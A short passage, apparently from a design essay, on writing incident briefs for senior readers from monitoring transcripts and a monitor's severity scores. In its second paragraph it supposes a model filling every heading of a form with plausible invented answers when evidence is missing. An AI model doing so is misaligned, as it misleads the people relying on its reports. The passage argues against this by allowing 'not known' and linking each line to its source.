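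This brief takes about a minute to read, compared with a few seconds for the original. The engineer had eleven other alerts that weekend, and a head of company who received twelve briefs like this might read none of them properly, so somebody has to choose which incidents get one. A sensible rule would be to write a brief whenever an incident bears on a decision the reader is about to make, even if its severity score is low. Whoever applies the rule has to know what those decisions are, and the monitor that rated this incident 4 out of 7 may not have had information about Monday's release.

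A model that had seen only the engineer's summary would have had to leave most of this form's headings empty or make up the answers. Empty headings would at least have warned the reader, but a model asked to complete every heading may write something plausible instead. The form should therefore accept "not known" as an answer, and each line should link to the part of the transcript that supports it.
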